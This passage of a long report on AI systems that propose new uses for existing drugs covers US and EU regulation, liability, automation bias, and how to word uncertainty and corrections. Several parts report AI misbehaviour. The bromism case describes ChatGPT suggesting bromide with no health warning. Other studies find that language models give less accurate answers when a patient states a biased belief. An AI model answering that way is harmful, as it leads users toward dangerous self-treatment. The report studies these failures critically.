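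Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion if the doctor has no time to check its reasoning. In a town hall recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that software built on a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. He also said the FDA has no specific advice on what usability testing would demonstrate this.

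### Four invented tools

| Tool | Probable status in the United States | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| An engine that ranks drug-disease pairs for laboratory researchers | Not a device | The maker promotes it for treating patients |
| An assistant that gives doctors a list of untested uses, with the papers | Exempt, but with real doubt | The doctor can't check the sources or the ranking |
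| The same assistant naming one drug for one patient | Device | No other option is clinically appropriate |
| A chatbot that recommends a drug to a patient | Device if its maker intends it for medical advice | It gives only general information |

The research engine does not need the exemption, because its maker does not intend it for patient care. A disclaimer helps but may not be enough, since the FDA can also consider advertising and other evidence of the maker's intent. If the maker told doctors that a high score was a reason to prescribe, the engine could count as a medical device. Websites that show scores to the public are harder to classify.

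Suppose a doctor gives the literature assistant a patient's diagnosis and failed treatments, and it returns eight approved drugs that nobody has tested for the disease. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a similar program, which matches a patient's information to peer-reviewed papers on related topics. None of the examples lists an untested use, and those that recommend drugs mostly refer to approved treatments or clinical guidelines. But the statute does not limit recommendations to approved uses, so the assistant is probably exempt if it supplies the papers.

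The ranking is a bigger problem than the list of drugs, because if the order comes from embeddings like TxGNN's, a doctor can read every paper and still not know why the first drug ranks above the eighth. Before releasing the product, a developer can ask the FDA for a formal opinion on whether it is a medical device.

When the assistant names one drug for one patient, it gives a specific treatment output, so it fails the third criterion. The FDA's tolerance is unlikely to apply, because the patient could usually join a trial, try another drug or choose care that relieves symptoms, and an untested use is hard to call the only clinically appropriate option. The developer could turn the answer into a list by adding a second, weaker drug, but that would not make the advice safer, and the FDA might still judge that the software directs the doctor.

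Patients with the best reason to try an unproven drug may also need it within days, as Joseph Coates did. Software intended for such emergencies would probably fail the fourth criterion as well, even if it offered a list.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so the patient chatbot does not qualify. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the agency does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products. It is much less clear how this applies to a general-purpose chatbot if its maker does not sell it for medical use but users ask it about drugs.

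In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked for advice on generative AI, which produces text or other content. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions are devices. For those that are, the FDA suggests judging risk by how strongly the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

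Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives FDA examples in which recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk and advising a patient how to adjust insulin is high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. The FDA would also look at how whole conversations are likely to go, because a chatbot can begin with general information and end by telling someone what to take. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA may consider software for patients riskier because they are less able to judge its answers. By these standards, telling someone with cancer to replace chemotherapy with ivermectin would be among the riskiest advice a chatbot could give.

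None of this is policy yet. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. Meanwhile, developers can seek clearance for narrow products. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol, supervised by clinicians, determines the treatment.

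### AI models behind a drug application

The FDA has a separate framework for AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It published the framework as a draft in January 2025, in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes it as a way to judge whether a model's output is credible for a specific purpose. There are seven steps:

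1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role, including any other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
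7. Decide whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can collect more evidence, reduce the model's influence or change the model.

Suppose a company uses AI to decide which trial patients can safely go home after their first dose. If the side effect could kill and no doctor reviews the decision, both parts of the risk are high, and the company needs strong evidence for the model. If every patient stays in the hospital anyway, the same model has little influence, and the company needs less evidence for it.

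The draft excludes drug discovery, including the ranking that first picks out a drug. The company still has to prove in the usual way that the drug works, and at that point it hardly matters where the idea came from. But if the company later uses AI to select the trial's patients or to build a comparison group from hospital records, the framework applies to that work.

The framework was still a draft in August 2026, according to Covington. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten shared principles for using AI to produce evidence about drugs (FDA, 2026). Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the FDA has since lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer, which makes the timing of further AI policy hard to predict.

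### What drug companies may say about unapproved uses

A company may not promote its drug for a use the FDA has not approved, but it may send doctors some scientific information about such uses. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025) lists the material the FDA's January 2025 guidance covers: journal reprints, clinical guidelines, reference texts and digital resources for clinicians. If the company follows the guidance, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication alone as evidence that the company is marketing the drug for a new use, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*.

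The company should make clear that the FDA has not approved the use, disclose the limits of the evidence and keep the material separate from its advertising. The publications must also meet scientific standards, and Goodwin's *How to (Finally) Get Your SIUU Out* (2025) notes that the final guidance describes these in more detail than the draft did. A list of AI predictions supported only by cell studies would probably not qualify. The guidance covers communications to health professionals, so it gives companies no similar protection when they write to patients.

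McCarter & English's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products* explains that the guidance applies to firms legally responsible for a product's labeling. An independent AI developer, such as a university or Every Cure, normally is not, so the guidance neither restricts nor protects it. Other laws still apply. For example, federal consumer law prohibits deceptive advertising, and a developer who sold fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disease would be selling an unapproved drug.

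A developer can also lose its independence if a drug company pays for the tool or influences its ranking. In 2020 Practice Fusion, an American maker of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle federal investigations. It had taken money from an opioid company in return for designing alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. To the doctors, the alerts looked like ordinary decision support. A company that paid to move its drug up a list of AI proposals could do similar damage, and doctors would find its influence just as hard to notice.

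More rules can apply when a drug company distributes the software. The decision support guidance does not cover the labeling of such software. The FDA finalized separate guidance in October 2026 on apps that drug companies provide for use with their medicines, as RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps* reports.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and it does more than store, send or simply search for information. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program that used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses was a device.

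Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher. It goes into class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and into class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require a check by a notified body, an independent organization that governments authorize to assess products.

The research engine would probably fall outside these rules, as would the literature assistant if it only searched for papers. The assistant would probably be covered if it selected drugs to suit a patient's record. If it named one drug for one patient, it would almost certainly be a device, perhaps a class III one if the drug was for cancer. Whether the chatbot is covered depends largely on what its maker intends, as in the United States.

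Under the AI Act, an AI device that needs a notified body's check counts as high-risk, so its maker must also manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which should cover the research engine as long as nobody sells it for patient care.

| EU rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | May 26, 2021 |
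| AI Act: duties of companies that make general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act: chatbots must make clear that they are AI | August 2, 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for medical devices | August 2, 2027 in the act as passed in 2024; August 2, 2028 under a delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products that go on sale after December 9, 2026 |

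A developer should check the act's current text before relying on either date for high-risk devices. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the device rules to take medical devices out of the part of the act where these duties apply directly.

### Who may be liable

A patient harmed by a drug that an AI system suggested could sue the prescriber for malpractice and could also sue the hospital or the developer. There seems to be no reported court decision on such a case, so lawyers have to reason from older decisions.

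An American hospital is generally responsible for the negligence of doctors it employs. It may also be liable for its own carelessness, such as buying a tool without checking it or continuing to use one after staff reported errors. Its contract with the developer may say which of them pays, but the patient can still sue both.

The developer's liability depends partly on whether a court sees the tool as a product or a publication. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not liable because the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go forward against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. A public table of drug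 scores resembles the encyclopedia, while a program that picks a drug for one patient looks more like a product.

A developer can also argue that the doctor made the final decision. That argument is weaker if the software did not show how uncertain its proposal was, and the developer cannot use it if a chatbot advised the patient directly. Exemption from the FDA's device rules does not prevent a lawsuit. Federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, but this protection does not cover exempt software, which the FDA has not reviewed.

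Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for faults that a doctor can't see, such as a program leaving out failed trials, but much less so for a doctor's own mistakes, such as ignoring a patient's kidney disease.

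The new EU directive makes it easier to sue developers. It treats software as a product, so a patient must prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not negligence. A court can presume some of these if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a business, and information by itself is still not a product. The Court of Justice applied that principle under the older law in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though a reader was hurt by following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have been minutes.

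### How strict the rules should be

The argument for light rules is strongest for rare diseases, where a patient's doctor may never have seen another case and a list of possible drugs could be the only lead. The developer of a tool that covers 18,000 diseases could not provide clinical evidence for each one, and the tool would fall behind the literature if every update needed permission. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response to the FDA's discussion paper, warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The risk of delay is real, although the Chamber represents companies that would save money under lighter rules.

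Free speech is another argument against regulating this software. A program that finds and summarizes papers does much the same work as a medical journal, and the US Constitution strongly protects publishing. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted an off-label use, because prosecutors had treated his speech itself as the crime. A developer who sells no drugs should have at least as good a claim to protection. The argument is weaker for false statements and for software that works out a treatment for a particular patient.

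The case for stricter rules is that doctors often cannot check the basis for a recommendation in practice, even if the software gives them everything they need. If the invented assistant lists eight drugs with five papers each, and a doctor spends 15 minutes on each paper, the review takes ten hours. Most doctors would read the software's summary instead. Even a doctor who read all 40 papers would not see the contrary trial the software had missed. The fourth criterion covers what the software enables doctors to do, not whether they do it.

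Making developers test the assumption behind the exemption would be better than requiring full FDA review for every such list, which would probably go too far, since doctors could ask a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had reviewed. A developer could give doctors 20 proposals to check in the time they would have in a clinic, with ten of the proposals containing planted errors such as a reversed effect or a retracted trial. If the doctors caught only three of the ten errors, the FDA would have good reason to conclude that the software does not enable independent review and to regulate it as a device.

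## Telling clinicians and patients how sure the system is

Most people who see a proposal will read a few lines on a screen, not the papers behind it, and those lines can make a weak hypothesis sound like advice. In experiments, both doctors and patients often accept wrong answers from AI systems, and adding references or explanations does not reliably prevent this. Developers therefore need to state the limits of the evidence in the message itself.

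### What a message should contain

A reader needs seven things to judge a proposal:

1. The claim, including the drug, the disease, the kind of patient and what should improve.
2. The highest level of evidence in people, or a plain statement that there is none.
3. The probability that the drug works, and where that figure comes from.
4. The strongest evidence against the claim.
5. The known harms, especially any that this disease makes more likely.
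6. What nobody has tested, such as the dose or the length of treatment.
7. What the reader should do next.

Here is a bad message about lorbutin, an invented blood pressure pill, and Halden's disease, an invented muscle disorder:

> Promising match found! Our AI analyzed 30 million papers and ranked lorbutin #1 for Halden's disease, with 94% confidence. Strong evidence shows that it targets a root cause of muscle loss. Lorbutin is FDA approved and has a proven safety record. See 12 references. Always talk to your doctor.

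The developer could defend almost every sentence. But the 94 percent is a ranking score, the FDA approved the drug for a different disease, and the "strong evidence" comes from cells. A good message about the same proposal would be longer:

> Lorbutin, a blood pressure pill, might slow muscle loss in adults with Halden's disease. A computer program suggested this by combining published papers, but nobody has shown that it works. The best evidence in people is a report on three patients. Two got stronger, but they might have improved without the drug. The strongest evidence against it is a study in which lorbutin did not slow muscle loss in mice. We estimate that lorbutin has about a 3 in 100 chance of working for this disease. Researchers have tested 200 of our earlier proposals with similar evidence, and 6 of those drugs worked. About 10 in 100 people who take lorbutin for high blood pressure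 get dizzy, and 1 in 100 faint. Halden's disease often lowers blood pressure, so your risk may be higher. Nobody knows the right dose for this disease, what happens after three months of treatment, or whether lorbutin is safe with steroids. This message is not a reason to start lorbutin or stop any treatment. The specialist who treats your Halden's disease can go over it with you and discuss whether there is a trial you could join. We last checked the evidence on December 1, 2026, and will post any correction on this page.

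With 6 successes in 200, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 in 100. No real system has a record like that yet, so for now the honest wording is "We do not know how often proposals like this one turn out to be right, but most untested uses of drugs fail." Chang and Zhu recommend that anyone reporting a score also state one conclusion that it does not support. Here, that statement could be "A high rank does not mean that the drug is likely to help you."

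A version for doctors should add the key sentence from each paper, the drug's other interactions, and how the concentration in the cell studies compares with the level in patients.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

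Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors who had error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20).

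If the errors hurt performance only in the three cases that contained them, performance in those cases was about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

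Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did include such a comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had difficult conditions. With an AI assistant, the doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations, compared with 62 percent without it. When the assistant was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time if they could see its suggestion and 39 percent if they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance, and the 39 percent shows that doctors often make the same mistakes unaided. (The tool's maker is among the authors' affiliations.)

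*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), the experiment closest to drug repurposing, tested beliefs about a treatment. It showed 118 physicians a series of 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether that patient recovered. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect and the labels were meaningless.

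The physicians treated 78 percent of the patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" and 37 percent of the others. Afterward they rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 67.6 in the first group and 47.2 in the second, though the correct answer was 0 for both. Much of the error came from crediting the drug with natural recoveries, since even the second rating was far above 0. The AI label added about 20 points. Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians online and told them nothing about how reliable the AI system was. Doctors in practice would know more about their patients, but a doctor who tries an AI-ranked drug for a disease that often improves by itself runs much the same risk of overrating the drug.

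Results from real clinics are scarcer but more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted with the consultation, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments in full. However, this comparison did not measure what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

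Most of this research is about diagnosis, where doctors can check the advice against years of experience. They have no such experience with an untested use of a drug, so they may be easier to mislead about it.

### Whether explanations and references help

Explanations do not reliably improve clinicians' performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, of which 13 measured whether explanations improved performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. One study found that clinicians agreed more with AI output that gave instructions than with output that described findings, which is a reason to avoid instructions like "consider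 prescribing".

The form of an AI system's explanation can affect how accurately clinicians diagnose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. A single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

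Radiologists were also more likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis when it came first in a ranked list (63 to 80 percent of the time) than when it was the only diagnosis given (25 to 31 percent). The formats were wrong on different cases, which may explain part of the gap. (GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, and on cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no clear advantage.) The ranked-list result is still a concern for repurposing tools, which mostly return ranked lists, and for American rules, which are more lenient toward a list than a single recommendation.

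References can raise people's trust in an AI answer even when the references don't support it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, and found that broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. But on their questions about vaccines and healthcare, references made no significant difference to trust.

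Li and Aral also colored passages by the AI's confidence. This lowered trust in the answer, whether people saw only the doubtful passages marked or the confident ones as well, and could make them reject good answers along with bad ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether such displays improve decisions. It gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of them wrong. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Scoring each step of the reasoning made them check less themselves, and no display reliably improved their accuracy.

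Developers should still supply references, because nobody can check a proposal without them. But a count like "12 references" mostly makes the proposal look more rigorous. Quoting the key sentence from each paper next to the strongest contrary result would be more useful, because the contrary result gives readers a specific reason for doubt.

### Numbers and words such as "promising"

One encouraging word can change how people judge the same facts. In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Krishnamurti and colleagues tested descriptions of a lung cancer drug that had shrunk tumors but had not yet been shown to extend life. According to AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation*, they randomly assigned 597 people to one of five versions. One gave only the facts, one added "promising", one added "breakthrough",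 and two explained the limits of the evidence.

Fierce Pharma's *JAMA* reports that about 25 percent of people who read a description calling a drug "promising" or a "breakthrough" thought it was very effective, compared with 11 percent of those who read only the facts. LabMedica's *Words That Inappropriately Enhance Perception of New Drug's Effectiveness* adds that 31 percent of the "breakthrough" group wrongly believed the drug was "proven to save lives", but only 10 to 16 percent did when the description explained how little researchers knew.

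Words for side effects mislead differently, because they can make patients overestimate the risk. The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients on statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its frequency at 34 percent on average, while those given the number estimated 8 percent. For "rare", the estimates were 18 and 2 percent. In European leaflets "rare" means at most 1 person in 1,000, so patients who read the word overestimated the risk by a factor of at least 180 on average. A message that called the benefit "promising" and the harms "rare" could therefore exaggerate both.

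Probabilities are easier to understand as counts of people. *Beyond Fracture Probability* notes that physicians who had often misjudged what a test result meant did much better when they got the same information as natural frequencies, such as "8 of every 100". But people can misread counts too. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, most dentists misread the benefit of a treatment in either format. Without treatment, 4 in 100 patients would lose several teeth. Many of the dentists who read that a treatment cut this risk by 25 percent thought that it would save 25 patients in 100, when it would save one. A message should give the risk both with and without treatment, as in "4 in 100 without the drug and 3 in 100 with it".

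A confidence percentage also needs a better source than the model's own estimate. In tests described in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a language model's answers expressed certainty in 14 percent of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80 percent when it had to give a number. Yet most people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, and one took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer. An uncalibrated percentage is therefore probably worse than none, and a calibrated one should come with the record of outcomes that supports it.

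### How patients judge wrong answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer real patients' questions from an online health service. Physicians sorted the answers by accuracy. Then 96 people without medical training judged a selection of them alongside answers from the service's doctors, without knowing who had written each one. They were only slightly more likely to call an AI answer valid when it was accurate (95 percent) than when it was inaccurate (87 percent). They called 81 percent of the doctors' answers valid. That is lower than the figure for inaccurate AI answers, but the difference could be due to chance, and the doctors' answers were often harder to understand.

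*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a much better result. Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges about common problems such as heartburn. Depending on the exchange, only 11 to 36 percent thought wrong advice was accurate. A confident or tentative tone made little difference, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. The evidence on tone and disclaimers is weak because they did not vary the two independently, and no clinician checked which answers were wrong.

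The most likely reason for the difference is that people already know something about heartburn and fever, while many of the questions in the earlier study were specialized. Proposals for rare diseases are more like the specialized questions, so patients will probably struggle to spot errors in them.

When people already have an opinion, AI advice can reinforce it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reports an experiment on self-diagnosis in which the direction of the AI's recommendation affected people's decisions, but its accuracy did not. Whether the AI's voice sounded human or mechanical also had no effect. The paper recommends asking users why their first guess might be wrong, especially before the AI confidently confirms it.

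### GRADE ratings

Medical reviewers already have a standard way to say how far people can trust the evidence for a treatment. GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations, rates the evidence for each outcome separately at one of four levels:

| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may be substantially different |
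| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different |

Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, too few patients, signs of unpublished results, and indirect evidence, such as results from a different kind of patient or for a substitute for the outcome that matters. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, such as when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

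The evidence that fish oil helps Raynaud's disease, for example, comes from a randomized trial, so its certainty rating starts at high. The trial had only 32 patients, which would lower the rating by one or two levels. It also measured blood flow in a laboratory instead of attacks in daily life, which could lower it by another. A reviewer would probably rate the certainty low or very low.

Reviewers use GRADE to rate a body of evidence, so they have to look for every relevant study, including failures, and explain each change in the rating. A model's confidence applies to one answer and may reflect only the papers the system happened to find.

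Evidence can also be rated high certainty when it shows that a drug doesn't work. In 2021 Cochrane found, with high certainty, that hydroxychloroquine made little or no difference to deaths from COVID-19. A developer who showed patients the words "high certainty" without the result could badly mislead them.

A message needs both a GRADE rating and a probability, because GRADE does not estimate the chance that an untested drug will work. Most new proposals will have a very low rating or no studies in people to rate. If there are none, the message should say "no studies in people", which is more informative to a patient than a grade. An AI system can help collect the studies, but trained reviewers should assign the rating and sign it.

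### Patients who act alone

In 2025, doctors described a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department with hallucinations, convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had wanted to cut chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide, which he bought online, in place of salt, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* and 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. Bromide builds up in the body and disturbs the brain, causing bromism, an illness that was fairly common when sedatives contained bromide. The man recovered after about three weeks in the hospital.

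The doctors never saw his conversation, so they don't know what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The man may have received an answer that was correct for a different use without realizing it, and checking the sources would not have caught that. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, OpenAI told the publication in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

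It is hard to find well-documented cases of people treating themselves with a repurposed drug because an AI system suggested it. This is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because a case reaches a journal only if the patient becomes ill, mentions the chatbot and has a doctor who writes it up. People who take a useless but harmless drug will never appear in the journals.

In March 2020, an Arizona man died after he and his wife swallowed chloroquine phosphate sold for treating fish tanks. She said they had heard on television that chloroquine might protect them from COVID-19. The product shared the drug's name but was not made for people, and the couple had no dose to follow and nobody to ask. A message about a drug that people can buy without a prescription should therefore warn against products made for animals, aquariums or laboratories.

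A patient's hopes can also distort the advice. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that the diagnostic accuracy of six language models fell markedly in simulated consultations when the patient expressed biased beliefs. Someone who has already settled on a drug may get a more favorable answer than someone who asks what is known about it.

### Withholding, referring or publishing

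Developers can hide an untested use from patients, show it with a referral to a clinician or trial, or publish every score.

Withholding a proposal protects the most people. In the earlier base-rate example, about eleven of every twelve endorsed pairs were wrong, and a patient has no way to tell which one is right. Publicity can lead many people to act on little evidence, as Cunningham reports for leucovorin and autism. But a developer who withholds a proposal can't stop a patient from asking a general-purpose chatbot, which may name the same drug without any warning. Withholding also takes away a possible last chance for people who have no other treatment.

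A referral keeps that chance and brings in someone who knows the patient's kidney function, other medicines and alternatives. But most new proposals have no trial, and many patients with rare diseases have no specialist nearby, in which case "Talk to your doctor" is close to useless. The message should name the trial or a center that treats the disease, or say that neither exists.

The case for publishing everything is that no developer can examine all of its own list. ARPA-H counts about 9,000 diseases without an approved treatment. If all of MATRIX's scores are public, outside scientists could spot a good candidate that Every Cure's staff never reached, or show that a highly ranked one had already failed. Dated public scores also keep a developer's mistakes on record. Publishing everything is also fairer, since most patients could not reach Every Cure's co-founder the way Joseph Coates's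 girlfriend did.

The argument for publishing the full list of proposals with their scores is persuasive for researchers but much weaker for patients, who would see a number without the harms or the contrary evidence. Supplement sellers could also quote high scores in advertisements. The best policy is probably to publish the full list as a research file and create patient pages only for proposals that a person has reviewed, each with a full message and a specific referral.

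The review should be stricter where patients have more to lose. In the earlier example of two patients, the drug was worth trying for the fatal disease at a 3 percent chance of working, but the mild disease required a 47 percent chance. A proposal with a 3 percent chance may deserve a page if the disease is fatal and untreatable, but should stay in the research file if a cream already controls the disease. This policy would not remove the risk, because the research file is open and somebody else could build a search page from it.

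### Correcting or withdrawing a proposal

People keep using information after they learn it was wrong. In a 1994 experiment, Johnson and Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint, but fewer did if the correction supplied another cause, such as arson. A withdrawal notice should therefore explain why the proposal once looked good.

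A developer can prepare for this before anyone sees the proposal:

1. Give each proposal a permanent number and a date, and list the events that will trigger a review, such as a retracted paper, a failed trial, a new safety warning or a mistake in the knowledge graph.
2. When one of them happens, decide whether to correct or withdraw. A correction is enough if the drug is still worth testing and only the estimate has changed. Withdraw the proposal if nothing is left to support it, or if the likely harm now exceeds the likely benefit.
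3. Keep the page at the same address with a notice at the top. If the page simply disappears, nothing contradicts the screenshots and copies that remain.
4. Contact the people who may be acting on it, including doctors and patients who signed up for alerts, patient groups, and journalists who covered the proposal. Voluntary alerts are better than tracking everyone who opened a page about a disease.
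5. Tell people who already take the drug what to do. Some drugs, including steroids and several blood pressure medicines, are dangerous to stop suddenly.
6. Mark the proposal as withdrawn in the public data file and tell developers who use that file. Otherwise another AI system may find the old version and cite it as support.

For lorbutin, the notice might read:

> On March 1, 2027, we withdrew our suggestion of lorbutin for Halden's disease. In a trial of 240 adults, people who took lorbutin lost muscle as fast as people who took a placebo. The patients in the early report had also started an exercise program, which may be why two of them got stronger. If you take lorbutin for Halden's disease, do not stop suddenly, because your blood pressure could rise sharply. Call the doctor who prescribed it.

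Speed matters because demand for a treatment can continue after the supporting evidence is gone, as it did for ivermectin after a preprint server withdrew the Egyptian study. The developer should also add the failed trial to the record on which its "3 in 100" figure is based. Otherwise, withdrawing failed proposals could make the remaining ones look better than they are.
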